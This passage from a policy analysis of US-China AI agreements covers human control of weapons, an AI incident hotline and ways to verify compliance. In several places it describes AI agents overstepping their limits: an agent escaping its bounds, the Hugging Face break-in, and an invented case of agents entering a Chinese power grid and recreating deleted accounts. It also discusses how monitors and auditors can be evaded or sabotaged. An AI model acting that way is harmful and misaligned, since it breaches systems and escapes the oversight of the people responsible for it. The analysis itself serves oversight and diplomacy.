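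The People's Liberation Army wants AI for command as well as for weapons. Its newspapers have complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions, so software that recommends a course of action appeals to it. The same weakness makes automation bias more dangerous, because an officer who lacks confidence is less likely to overrule the software. The Communist Party's insistence on controlling the army may discourage letting machines decide, but it could also lead Beijing to use AI to direct distant units more closely.

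In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. He cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran, according to The Straits Times. The American doctrine cites adversaries' progress as a reason for more autonomy. An official in either country can so defend a faster system by pointing to the other country, which is a practical argument for the two to set limits together.

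### A promise neither side can observe

Neither country can easily verify that people in the other decide when to launch weapons, because a missile looks the same on radar whether a person or a computer ordered its launch. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether an officer read a computer's recommendation before accepting it. A crew may be able to change one software setting in seconds so that a person only supervises the system instead of making the decision. A government could show its rival a log of the decision, but it could also forge one, and a real log might reveal how its defences work. Even an accurate log would show only that someone pressed a button after, say, four seconds, not whether they had thought about the decision.

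A sceptic could conclude that the promise is worthless. The usual reply is that it still influences doctrine, training and talks during a crisis.

The evidence on doctrine is mixed. Directive 3000.09 shows that a written rule can affect weapons without foreign inspectors, because designers have to build in controls and officials have to sign approvals. But the United States adopted that rule for its own reasons, and the call for prudence in Lima did not prevent the revised targeting doctrine 17 months later. The Shenzhen understanding will matter more if it appears in the next version of the directive, in Project Agincourt's instructions or in their Chinese equivalents, because officers can't be expected to follow a statement from a television interview.

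The case for training is stronger. Crews under pressure tend to do what they have practised, so each side could include wrong AI recommendations in its exercises and reward officers who reject them. This would cost little and would help the side that did it, even if the other side did not.

In a crisis, the promise would give the government that was attacked a reason to ask who ordered the attack, and the other government a reason to have an answer ready. But it could also make a government less honest. If an American drone sank a Chinese ship by mistake, Washington would have to either admit that a machine had acted alone, in breach of the promise, or let Beijing believe that a person had ordered the attack. The agreement should therefore state that a government that promptly admits a malfunction will not be treated as having broken it. That sentence would fit in the memorandum on military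 crisis communication that the two countries planned in September, as reported by CBS News.

A promise to leave decisions to humans is most believable for nuclear weapons, because no leader wants to lose control of their own arsenal. It is less believable for battles that the faster side would win.

### A possible text

> 1. Only a person may order the use of a nuclear weapon. People must also be the ones who judge any warning of a nuclear attack and carry out any order to launch.
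> 2. A named commander must approve each attack, including any cyberattack, on the other party's armed forces, nuclear command systems or critical infrastructure.
> 3. A defensive system may fire without approval for each shot only if it fires at incoming missiles, shells or uncrewed aircraft, a named commander has approved the area and period in which it may fire, and a person who can stop it is on watch.

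The third point would let the ship defend itself against the faster missile but require a person to decide before it fired at a crewed aircraft. That requirement would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile.

The second point uses "armed forces" instead of "territory" because the two governments would otherwise have to settle whether Taiwan was part of China's territory. Intelligence agencies would resist its coverage of cyberattacks. The Pentagon might object that the rule would stop a drone from choosing a new target after losing its radio link. Either government could get around the rule by treating a month of drone strikes as one attack with one approval, so the text would need a time limit, perhaps 24 hours. A government that could not name the commander who approved an attack would probably have broken the rule.

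The two governments could adopt the nuclear point separately, because the second and third points could limit American weapons enough to require congressional approval. The nuclear point would add warning and launch to what both governments already accepted in Lima.

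## Warning the other side about an AI incident

A commander who learns that foreign AI agents are inside a power company's computers has to judge whether the country is under attack. The company's records may not be enough to tell, because an accident and an attack can leave the same traces. The incident channel should give the commander a quick explanation from the other government. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set it up, but neither government has published a procedure for using it.

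### The channel so far

The United States proposed the channel on 20 September as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Xinhua mentioned only issues "relating to AI" in its report of the same meeting (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The next day Bessent called the channel an "incident line" and said he wanted "constant communications" on it (Qazinform, *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*). He told CNBC that the two sides would then discuss protocols so they could agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state actors (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*).

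The leaders' agreement followed within days. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that by mid-November the channel was still not working and messages about AI went mostly through direct contact between senior officials. Bessent expected the two countries to work out at the Shenzhen talks how they would warn each other. But according to The Straits Times, the Chinese readout of the summit included only a general promise of closer cooperation on AI, and in the CNBC interview that Lawder and Chiacu reported, Bessent talked about military decisions rather than warnings. The channel was probably still not working in early December.

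Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November that a hotline could be "a step in the right direction". But if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also argued in the Bulletin article, which EconoTimes summarised, that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond to one.

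### What earlier lines teach

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up the next year was a teleprinter link, not a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, so nobody had to improvise through an interpreter, and operators exchanged test messages every hour. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, during the Six-Day War in June 1967, Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft it was sending towards the ship were going to investigate. Soviet forces could check this by watching the aircraft.

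A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required each to notify the other at once of an accidental, unauthorised or "unexplained" incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The word "unexplained" is worth copying in an AI agreement, because it lets a government send a warning before it understands what has happened.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with American and Soviet warships that harassed and sometimes rammed each other. It set rules for specific acts. For example, crews could not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks, and they had to signal certain manoeuvres. Naval officers met every year to review incidents, and they kept meeting through the worst years of the early 1980s, partly because the subject was narrow and technical. AI incidents are harder to trace to a country, because a captain can usually see whose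 ship came too close, but an agent running on a rented computer has no visible sign of where it came from.

American and Chinese leaders have had a direct telephone link since 1998, and their defence ministries since 2008. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Washington said it had the wrong location for its intended target, an explanation many Chinese people never believed. President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for a week. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. Beijing later said the shooting had spoiled the atmosphere for talking.

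The equipment was not at fault in these cases. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Refusing a call is also a way to show anger. An AI channel should therefore separate the exchange of facts from conversation between leaders, so that Beijing can refuse to talk and still receive and acknowledge the facts.

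### What counts as an incident

In September Bessent described the channel as covering incidents that could affect national security, and in November as covering serious incidents involving a country's own models. Under the November version, if an American company ran a Chinese open-weight model and its agents broke into a Chinese bank, each government could say that the other should have sent the warning. The duty to warn should fall on the government of whoever runs the agent.

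On 21 September, the day after the New York meeting, OpenAI proposed shared classes of AI incidents. Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that the company wants international standards for incidents in pre-release tests and in the real world. The proposal includes common severity levels and reporting thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

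Severity levels would help a duty officer, because choosing a number is much faster than writing an assessment. The division between tests and the real world is less useful to a government receiving a warning, since the July break-in at Hugging Face began in a test and ended in another company's systems. OpenAI would also work through existing networks of countries such as India, Japan and Britain. NDTV Profit does not name China among them, so Cai Cuihong's objection to American-defined frameworks would apply.

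For a bilateral channel, a short list based on the danger to the other country may work better.

| Incident | When to send a warning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A covered model's weights are missing and criminals or terrorists may have them | A government that suspects the other of the theft will probably keep quiet |
| Escaped agent | An agent has left its limits and may have reached a system in the other country | The operator may not know where the agent went |
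| AI-run intrusion | Criminals are using AI to attack the other country's hospitals, banks or power supply | A government could blame criminals for its own operation |
| Dangerous test result | The model is already public or stolen, so others can use the ability | Routine results would crowd out urgent ones; they belong in the regular reports on testing |

Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether a market crash would count as an AI incident. Financial regulators have their own contacts, and including crashes would bring in events that have little to do with frontier models.

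A warning is due when the other government, knowing only what it can see at home, would have reason to suspect a deliberate attack. This is a better test of how grave an incident is than the amount of damage, because an agent that sits in a power company's network and breaks nothing may frighten Beijing more than one that wipes a shop's website. A warning is also due when the incident could cause serious harm in the other country within days, regardless of who would be blamed.

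Officials will rarely be certain. Let *p* be the probability that the incident is real, *H* the harm done by silence if it is, and *F* the harm done by a false alarm. Sending the warning is the better choice when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*).

If staying silent about a real incident would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, an official should send a warning whenever the probability that the incident is real is above 1/21, or about 5%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but rough estimates are enough to show that waiting for proof is usually a mistake. Most warnings sent near that threshold would turn out to be false, so each side needs a routine way to withdraw a warning without embarrassment.

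### How soon to report

Governments can warn each other only about what they know, and AI companies have been slow to tell them. On 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing incidents even before it has finished investigating them, and published six previously unreported incidents, including one from October 2025. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot had also reported incidents months after they happened.

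The agreement therefore needs one deadline for companies and another for governments. An hour for each would be demanding but not unreasonable, since China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report major cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within an hour since November 2025. A first report made that quickly can contain very little, so the sender would have to send an update within a day and a full account within perhaps a month.

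No federal rule imposes a similar duty on American AI laboratories. If a laboratory's AI agents broke into a Chinese power station's computer systems, the station would probably alert the Chinese government before the laboratory alerted the US government. The first useful message between the two governments would then be a question from China, so the procedure has to cover questions as well as warnings.

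### Who sits at each end

Bessent and He Lifeng have the authority to speak for their governments, but neither has the technical knowledge to interpret server logs, and the time difference means that one will usually be asleep while the other is working. The armed forces, by contrast, have people on duty all night. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, because one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity so fast that the other mistook the response for an attack. But after an accident at a civilian laboratory, a message from a general could itself cause alarm, and Beijing has refused military calls before.

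CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, could read the logs from an incident, but neither could find out by itself whether its own country's spies were behind an intrusion. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, according to The Straits Times, but the United States has no natural counterpart.

A workable arrangement would put an engineer, a translator and a duty officer at a desk on each side at all hours, with a senior official on call and a link to the military line. The leaders would approve the wording of the first messages in advance. The duty officer could then fill in the times and addresses without asking anyone, which would avoid the delay that Freeman describes. Beijing would not have to trust a junior officer's judgment, because the officer would only be completing a form.

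The desks would also need practice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Daily test messages and a joint drill every few months would build that habit. If a desk stopped answering, the two sides would find out during a test rather than during an incident.

### What each side sends and owes

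The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. That much detail suits the full account a month later, but the first message need only cover when the activity began, which addresses and accounts it uses, what the sender has done to stop it, what the sender still does not know, and when the next message will come.

The warning also needs a line on the cause. Jiang suggests that a government could describe an unusual AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. In the first hours it should nearly always say "still under investigation", because a government that says "accidental" and then has to correct itself will find it harder to persuade anyone the second time.

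The receiver should acknowledge the message within 15 minutes, pass the technical details to the company under threat, and report back whether the activity has stopped. It should also keep the warning out of the press for an agreed period, perhaps a week, because a government that expects its warning to be published will hesitate to send it. No government would promise never to retaliate, but it might promise to use the channel to ask about the incident before retaliating, unless people are already being hurt.

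### Getting the facts from companies

Lim and Kok give the lack of private-sector involvement as one reason to doubt that the two countries will use the system. OpenAI partly addresses this gap in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which proposes that developers promptly notify the victim in writing when a model under development gets past another organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. The company also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents but is still working out which ones.

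Direct notice from the AI company to the victim would help an American hospital more than a Chinese power company. A letter from a San Francisco laboratory might sit unread over a weekend or reach China's security ministry with no explanation from Washington. The word "materially" could also exclude an incident in which an agent tried and failed to get into a control room, which Beijing would still want explained. The company should therefore tell its own government at the same time as the victim, and should report failed attempts on critical infrastructure as well as successful ones.

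Bessent wants laboratories to be liable for what their agents do. He said the Hugging Face break-in was the responsibility of OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents". Liability encourages care but gives a company's lawyers a reason to delay a report. The penalty for hiding an incident should therefore be much larger than the penalty for having one. The national desks should also take reports from outsiders because, as Gizmodo reported, outside researchers revealed one of OpenAI's incidents before the company did.

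Put together, the core of the procedure could be short:

> 1. Each party will staff a desk at all hours and acknowledge every message within 15 minutes.
> 2. Each party will require companies under its authority to report a suspected incident on the agreed list within one hour, and will warn the other party within one hour of learning of it.
> 3. Either party may ask whether activity on its networks comes from the other's companies, and the other party will give a first answer within two hours.
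> 4. A warning is not an admission of fault, and neither party will treat a prompt warning as a breach of this agreement.

### Agents in a Chinese power company

An invented case shows how the procedure might work, though the danger behind it has some basis in fact. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) criticises the technology industry for ignoring a real danger that had already arisen between the two countries.

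An American laboratory is training agents to forecast electricity demand. The agents cannot find figures for one Chinese province, but one of them finds an engineer's password in published software. At 2 a.m. Beijing time on a Sunday in January (1 p.m. Saturday in Washington), it logs in to the province's power company.

| Beijing time | What Beijing sees | What Washington knows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 a.m. | Nothing | Nothing; the laboratory's log records the login, but nobody has read it |
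| 5 a.m. | The power company finds hundreds of logins from rented computers in the United States | Nothing |
| 6 a.m. | The security ministry learns that the intruder is looking for a way from the office network to the control room | Nothing |
| 7 a.m. | The intruder works faster than people could and makes a new account whenever staff delete one | An American cloud company has received an automatic complaint but has not opened it |
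| 8 a.m. | Officials have to decide what to do | Still nothing |

By 8 a.m. the agents have taken about 1,440 actions, assuming they work at the average pace of those in the Hugging Face log. Their goal is to get the figures stored beside the control system, not to switch anything off, but Beijing cannot see that. In 2024 American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in American utilities to be able to disrupt them in a crisis, which China denied. An official in Beijing could easily conclude that the Americans were now doing the same.

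Without a warning channel, Beijing might order its hackers to disable the rented computers. The cloud company, which also serves American hospitals, would report a Chinese attack. Washington would then face a real attack without knowing what had provoked it.

With a channel, Beijing's desk sends a question at 8 a.m. with the times and addresses, and Washington acknowledges it by 8:15. The cloud company identifies its customer by 9:00, and the laboratory pauses its agents at 9:30. At 10:00, just inside the two-hour limit, Washington replies:

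> The activity you reported comes from computers rented by an American company. We are still investigating the cause. The company paused its agents at 9:30 Beijing time. We attach the 41 addresses and three passwords the agents used. They may also have created accounts we have not found. Please block the addresses, change the passwords and tell us of any activity after 9:30. We will write again by noon.

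Beijing's engineers can check this by seeing whether the logins stopped at 9:30 and whether the addresses match. A government that wanted to stay in the network would also be reluctant to hand over the passwords it was using.

A new login could still appear at 10:40 from an address that is not on the list, because the laboratory overlooked one copy of its agents, as OpenAI did in July. Because Washington warned that the list might have gaps and asked for reports, Beijing can send the new address and wait for an answer. If Washington had written that the accident was over, Beijing would suspect that the message was cover for a second intrusion.

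American spies might also be in the same network. The duty officer would not know, and the NSA would not say. A promise that no American agency was present might therefore be false, and Beijing might later prove it. The standard form should never include such a promise, so that Beijing learns nothing from its absence.

Timing can also affect how a warning is received. Suppose the laboratory had noticed first, and Washington had written to Beijing at 3 a.m., in a week of tension over Taiwan, to say that American agents were inside the Chinese power grid. Beijing could take the message as a threat. Including the technical details and a request to lock the agents out would make that less likely.

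### Objections

A government that warns a rival about an AI incident also exposes a weakness. If Washington reports that an American laboratory has lost control of its agents, Beijing learns that the laboratory's safeguards are poor and perhaps which methods got past them. In the power company case, the warning would give away little, because Beijing already has the evidence in its own logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and a list of addresses would qualify.

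Warning the other side about stolen weights is much harder. Washington might reasonably fear that Chinese intelligence would respond to a warning by looking for the stolen copy. It would probably warn Beijing only when criminals were about to use the model, and a drafter should expect no more than that.

A warning may also be false, either by mistake or deliberately. A government could falsely report an accident to slow the other side's response while its own hackers kept working. The Belgrade bombing shows that an explanation alone achieves little when the receiver already suspects hostile intent. The best safeguards are details that the receiver can check and a rule that no warning obliges either side to lower its defences. A government could still send accurate details about one intrusion to distract attention from another, so the receiver should keep searching its networks after the activity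 listed in the warning stops.

The most common failure may be silence. A company may hide an incident, an official may hope that nobody noticed, and Beijing may again leave a call unanswered for days. The right to ask questions helps because the victim's government doesn't have to wait for the other to volunteer information. It could also learn something from a refusal to answer, although in a crisis it might read the refusal as a sign of guilt. At their yearly review, officials could compare the messages sent with the incidents that have since become public. The channel would have failed if several of those incidents had reached the other country and the desks had exchanged only test messages.

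## Checking that both sides comply

The clauses on testing, model weights and agents would require companies to do things that a foreign government cannot see. If Beijing announced that a Chinese laboratory had tested a new model for two weeks and found nothing dangerous, Washington would want evidence. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue and the incident channel have no mechanisms for verification (checking that the other side keeps its commitments) or enforcement. Verification also helps a government that complies, because it can then prove that it did.

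### Why missiles are easier to check

The New START treaty of 2010 let American and Russian inspectors make up to 18 visits a year to each other's nuclear bases. They could count missiles, which are large, come from a few factories and have one use. When inspectors checked how many warheads a missile carried, the host could cover the warheads, so the inspectors learned the number without seeing the design.

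AI models are much harder to count than warheads. A one-terabyte model fits on a drive the size of a phone, and deleting one copy in front of an inspector doesn't prove that no others exist. The chips are easier to find, but they can switch within hours from training a forbidden model to answering a hospital's questions. There is also no obvious equivalent of the cover that hides a warhead's design during an inspection. An inspector who wants to know how a company trained a model, or what it can do, needs access to the weights, data and code, which the company and its government most want to hide.

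Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the most detailed public account of how checks might work. They propose to keep track of computing power, because frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips for months, while electricity has many other uses and algorithms take up almost no space. Companies would confidentially declare their large groups of chips and what they used them for. A verifier would then have to answer four questions:

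1. Did the company do the work it declared?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres do any other large job?
4. Does anyone have a large data centre that nobody declared?

A government that wanted to cheat would do it on whichever question had the weakest check, so excellent answers to three of the questions help little if nobody asks the fourth.

The approach leaves a gap in checking the clause on agents. It covers jobs that use thousands of chips for months, but a company needs far fewer chips to run a handful of agents on a trained model. Most of the methods that follow could miss a small team running a dangerous agent.

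### Published reports and tests of released models

The least intrusive check is to read what developers publish and test the models they release. American and British testers already do this with Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, as they did with Kimi K3 in July. If China officially reported that a model could not break into a well-defended network and British testers then found that it could, Beijing would have to explain the difference.

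Testing the public version of a model reveals little about what happened before release, because a dangerous model may have gone through every agreed test and a harmless one may have skipped them all. It also can't reveal a model that a company or an army uses only internally. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer might recognise the testers from their accounts or questions and give them a safer version. Baker and colleagues list these limits, though they think a developer might find it hard to spot the testers.

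Developers also decide what goes into their reports. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlighted this as a concession that a long report may be incomplete.

A simple step would make published evidence more useful. Before release, the developer could calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, and send it to both governments with the date and result of the official test. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the code, so they would stay secret. When the developer later published the weights, anyone could recalculate the fingerprint and check whether the released model was the one named in the test report.

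The fingerprint would show that the model existed on a certain date, but not that the test was honest or even took place. It would also work better for Chinese companies' models, because those companies publish more of their best weights. For a closed American model, someone inside the company would have to confirm that the fingerprint matched the model customers were using.

### Intelligence and whistleblowers

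Governments don't need permission to spy on each other's AI programmes. They will do so whatever they sign, and some of what they learn will help show whether the other side is complying. Baker and colleagues report that even the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has its own nuclear inspectors, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

Intelligence is a poor basis for a public accusation, however, because showing the evidence can expose the source. Hacking a laboratory to check whether it ran its tests would also look the same as hacking it to steal model weights. Drafters could borrow from the American-Soviet agreements of 1972, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of observation. A similar promise could protect satellite observation of data centres, but neither government would extend it to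 hacking.

Employees are a more promising source, since building a frontier model takes many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only 10 people know, it falls to about 10%. The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, which overstates the chance of a report because people who fear the same boss tend to stay silent together.

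Baker and colleagues propose a formal programme to make employees more likely to expose violations. Employees could confidentially see some of what their company had declared, so that they could recognise false statements. Each would regularly meet a verifier in person, which would make it harder to silence an employee unnoticed. The programme might also offer rewards and accept anonymous reports. Verifiers could interview staff who had not come forward and look for inconsistencies. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

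A company could evade all this by limiting the violation to a few people whom the security services had vetted and watched. That will become easier as AI does more of the work. AI already writes most of the code at leading laboratories, so a secret project may soon need far fewer than 200 people. Baker and colleagues suggest that the AI systems doing this work could be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them, although someone would have to check that training too.

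Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could start quickly. The main obstacle is legal. A Chinese engineer who told an American official about an untested model could be prosecuted for espionage, and an American engineer who told a Chinese official might lose a job and a security clearance, or face worse. The first version should therefore let employees report to their own country's testers, and require those testers to tell the other side how many reports they received and how they resolved them. This would offer only weak protection if the government itself had ordered the violation.

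### Auditors from outside the company

An auditor can see much more than the public and could, for example, compare the date on a test report with the records of the computers that ran the test. Spending can also provide evidence. Baker and colleagues remark that a large AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations would deserve closer scrutiny.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the end of September on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Each company promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who would judge whether its controls and monitoring worked. The companies also promised to monitor their models for unintended hacking. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no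 common auditor or single testing method.

The accord gives China little evidence of compliance. If OpenAI and Google hire different auditors who use different methods, their favourable reports may not mean the same thing. A company can also replace an auditor who is too strict. Chinese regulators have legal powers to inspect that American auditors lack, but they answer to a government that wants its companies to succeed, so Washington would trust their reports no more than Beijing would trust OpenAI's auditor.

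The two governments could partly address this with a common checklist and a rule that companies do not choose their own auditors. If neither government would admit the other's auditors, both might accept auditors from a country on reasonable terms with each, such as Singapore. These auditors would need skills that few people outside the leading companies have.

Ordinary audits are possible today, but a company trying to deceive its auditor could prepare a separate set of records for the visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a four-level scale of AI audits devised by Miles Brundage and others. The top level is meant to catch active deception through short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring. The scale's designers think this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

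### Evaluators who work inside the company

Amodei's embedded evaluators would stay at the company after an auditor had left. They would have much the same access as an employee, so they could check whether the company followed its own safety practices and report incidents. Amodei calls this the key step for making any promise about pacing verifiable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

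Anthropic committed itself to the idea in September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The first arrangement to become public was Anthropic's with METR, announced on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms:

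| Subject | What METR can do |
|---|---|
| Customer data, legally privileged papers, model architecture | No access |
| Findings on risks, incidents and company practices | Publish without Anthropic's approval |
| Passages that Anthropic wants removed | Anthropic may require narrow redactions; METR may object to them in public without revealing the content |

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

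An embedded evaluator could establish, as nobody outside the company can, whether the official test came before or after the company began using the model internally, and whether the tested version was the one that went on sale. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June might have seen the warning about its agents and asked why the hacking test was still running. This is the best argument for embedding evaluators, because the worst known incident of the year began with a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

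Six people can't watch a company of thousands, though. The company could run a sensitive project in a subsidiary or classify it as government work, and not mention it to them. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that experts doubt the evaluators' independence because the companies select them. An evaluator who spends a year in a company's office may also come to see things as its staff do.

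Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside large banks. But a bank cannot choose its supervisor, and the supervisor has legal authority over the bank. Even so, supervision can fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had noticed some of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

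*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes an arrangement closer to the banking model. The authorities would supply full-time auditors to organisations at high risk of doing forbidden research, and an AI system would read all the code those organisations wrote. The system would report only possible violations, so human inspectors would never see the rest of the code. The paper acknowledges that inspectors would have to make sure that the system read every piece of code, that nobody had tricked it and that it was not sabotaging the review.

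The two governments would almost certainly refuse to let each other's citizens work inside their best laboratories. Each could instead place its own evaluators in its own country's laboratories and have them send the other side a short signed statement for each covered model. The statement would give the model's fingerprint, the dates of the tests, the results and anything the evaluators were not allowed to see. Evaluators from both countries could then meet and question each other. Chinese evaluators would be under pressure to sign what their government wanted, and American ones might be too, as the White House's treatment of CAISI suggests. If either country's evaluators reported no exceptions or refusals of access in two years of statements, the other side should assume that they were not free to report any.

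In November Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for American legislation. For now, embedding evaluators is a voluntary trial in one country, and nobody has shown publicly how it would work in a Chinese company.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

People inside a company can check only the places they know about. To find out whether a company or an army could be training an untested model elsewhere, a verifier has to know where the chips are.

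Under the system Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors would track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, using identity numbers that are hard to fake and perhaps sealed cameras. This is easier because very few factories make advanced chips. Chips already sold are harder to track, since verifiers would have to trace them after the fact.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies heavily on such counts. Its draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, goes much further than anything either government has discussed. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Countries would move their chips into monitored sites, and challenge inspections would help find any that were missing.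 Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist and that verification could leak sensitive information.

The draft is still useful because it shows how small a hidden site could be. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. A thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ in

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A large company may own hundreds of thousands of chips, so inspectors would be looking for less than 1% of its stock. An agreement that only requires tests before release is easier to check, because it covers models near the frontier, which take far more computing to train, though a site of a thousand chips could still run a stolen model.

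Inspecting a declared site is fairly straightforward. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates inspections as currently deployable, but warns that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Some inspections might be done remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video walkthroughs in which a remote auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go, and rates them as relatively established though relatively invasive. The auditor has to choose the route because otherwise the company could film a room it had prepared in advance.

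Nobody could inspect every site every month, so inspectors would choose at random. Suppose 100 data centres are on the list, five break the rules, and inspectors visit 20. The first of the five has an 80 in 100 chance of escaping the sample. If it escapes, the next has a 79 in 99 chance, and so on. The chance that inspectors find at least one is

1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96) ≈ 68%.

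| Sites inspected, of 100 | Chance of finding a breach if 1 site breaks the rules | If 5 sites break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% |
| 50 | 50% | 97% |

If the five sites keep breaking the agreement and inspectors draw a new sample of 20 every three months, the chance of finding at least one within a year rises to about 99%. But this is true only if inspectors notice the breach whenever they enter one of those sites. If they notice only half the time, the 68% chance from a single round of inspections falls to about 41%. Inspectors could well miss a breach, because a room full of chips looks much the same whatever the chips are calculating.

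The same inspections cannot find a breach at a 101st site that was never on the list. For undeclared sites, verifiers would need other evidence, such as satellite pictures, electricity records, building contracts or a tip from an employee. Large data centres are easy to spot, but a government could build one underground or put the chips in what looks like an ordinary factory. It could also spread the training over many small sites, which developers are learning to do. Each of these methods involves more people, which makes a leak more likely.

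China has a particular reason to refuse a chip count. A full list would reveal how many American chips had reached the country in breach of export controls, where they were, and how many chips China makes itself. Washington could use the list to tighten the controls, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats export enforcement as a trial run for checks on international agreements. Chinese officials would probably see export enforcement as the real purpose of the count. Washington could promise not to use the list in export cases, but the Commerce Department would be reluctant to ignore evidence of smuggling, and Congress might not let it. Without such a promise, Beijing would have a strong incentive to leave out the sites that matter most.

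### Monitoring chips and network traffic

Counting chips does not show what they are used for, so some researchers want the chips to record their own activity. Secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved basic software, could force the chip to log its work. The chip could then sign a certificate stating that a particular model was produced from particular code and data. Confidential computing, the encryption technique that RAND's experts valued for protecting weights, could also let a verifier test a company's model without the verifier seeing the weights or the company seeing the test questions.

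Both features exist, and Britain's AISI has used confidential computing in a trial with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to rely on if a government attacks them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. If the features on existing chips turn out to be flawed, the chips will need replacing, and four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

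The two countries also distrust each other's chips. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. American officials would be at least as suspicious of a certificate signed by a Huawei chip.

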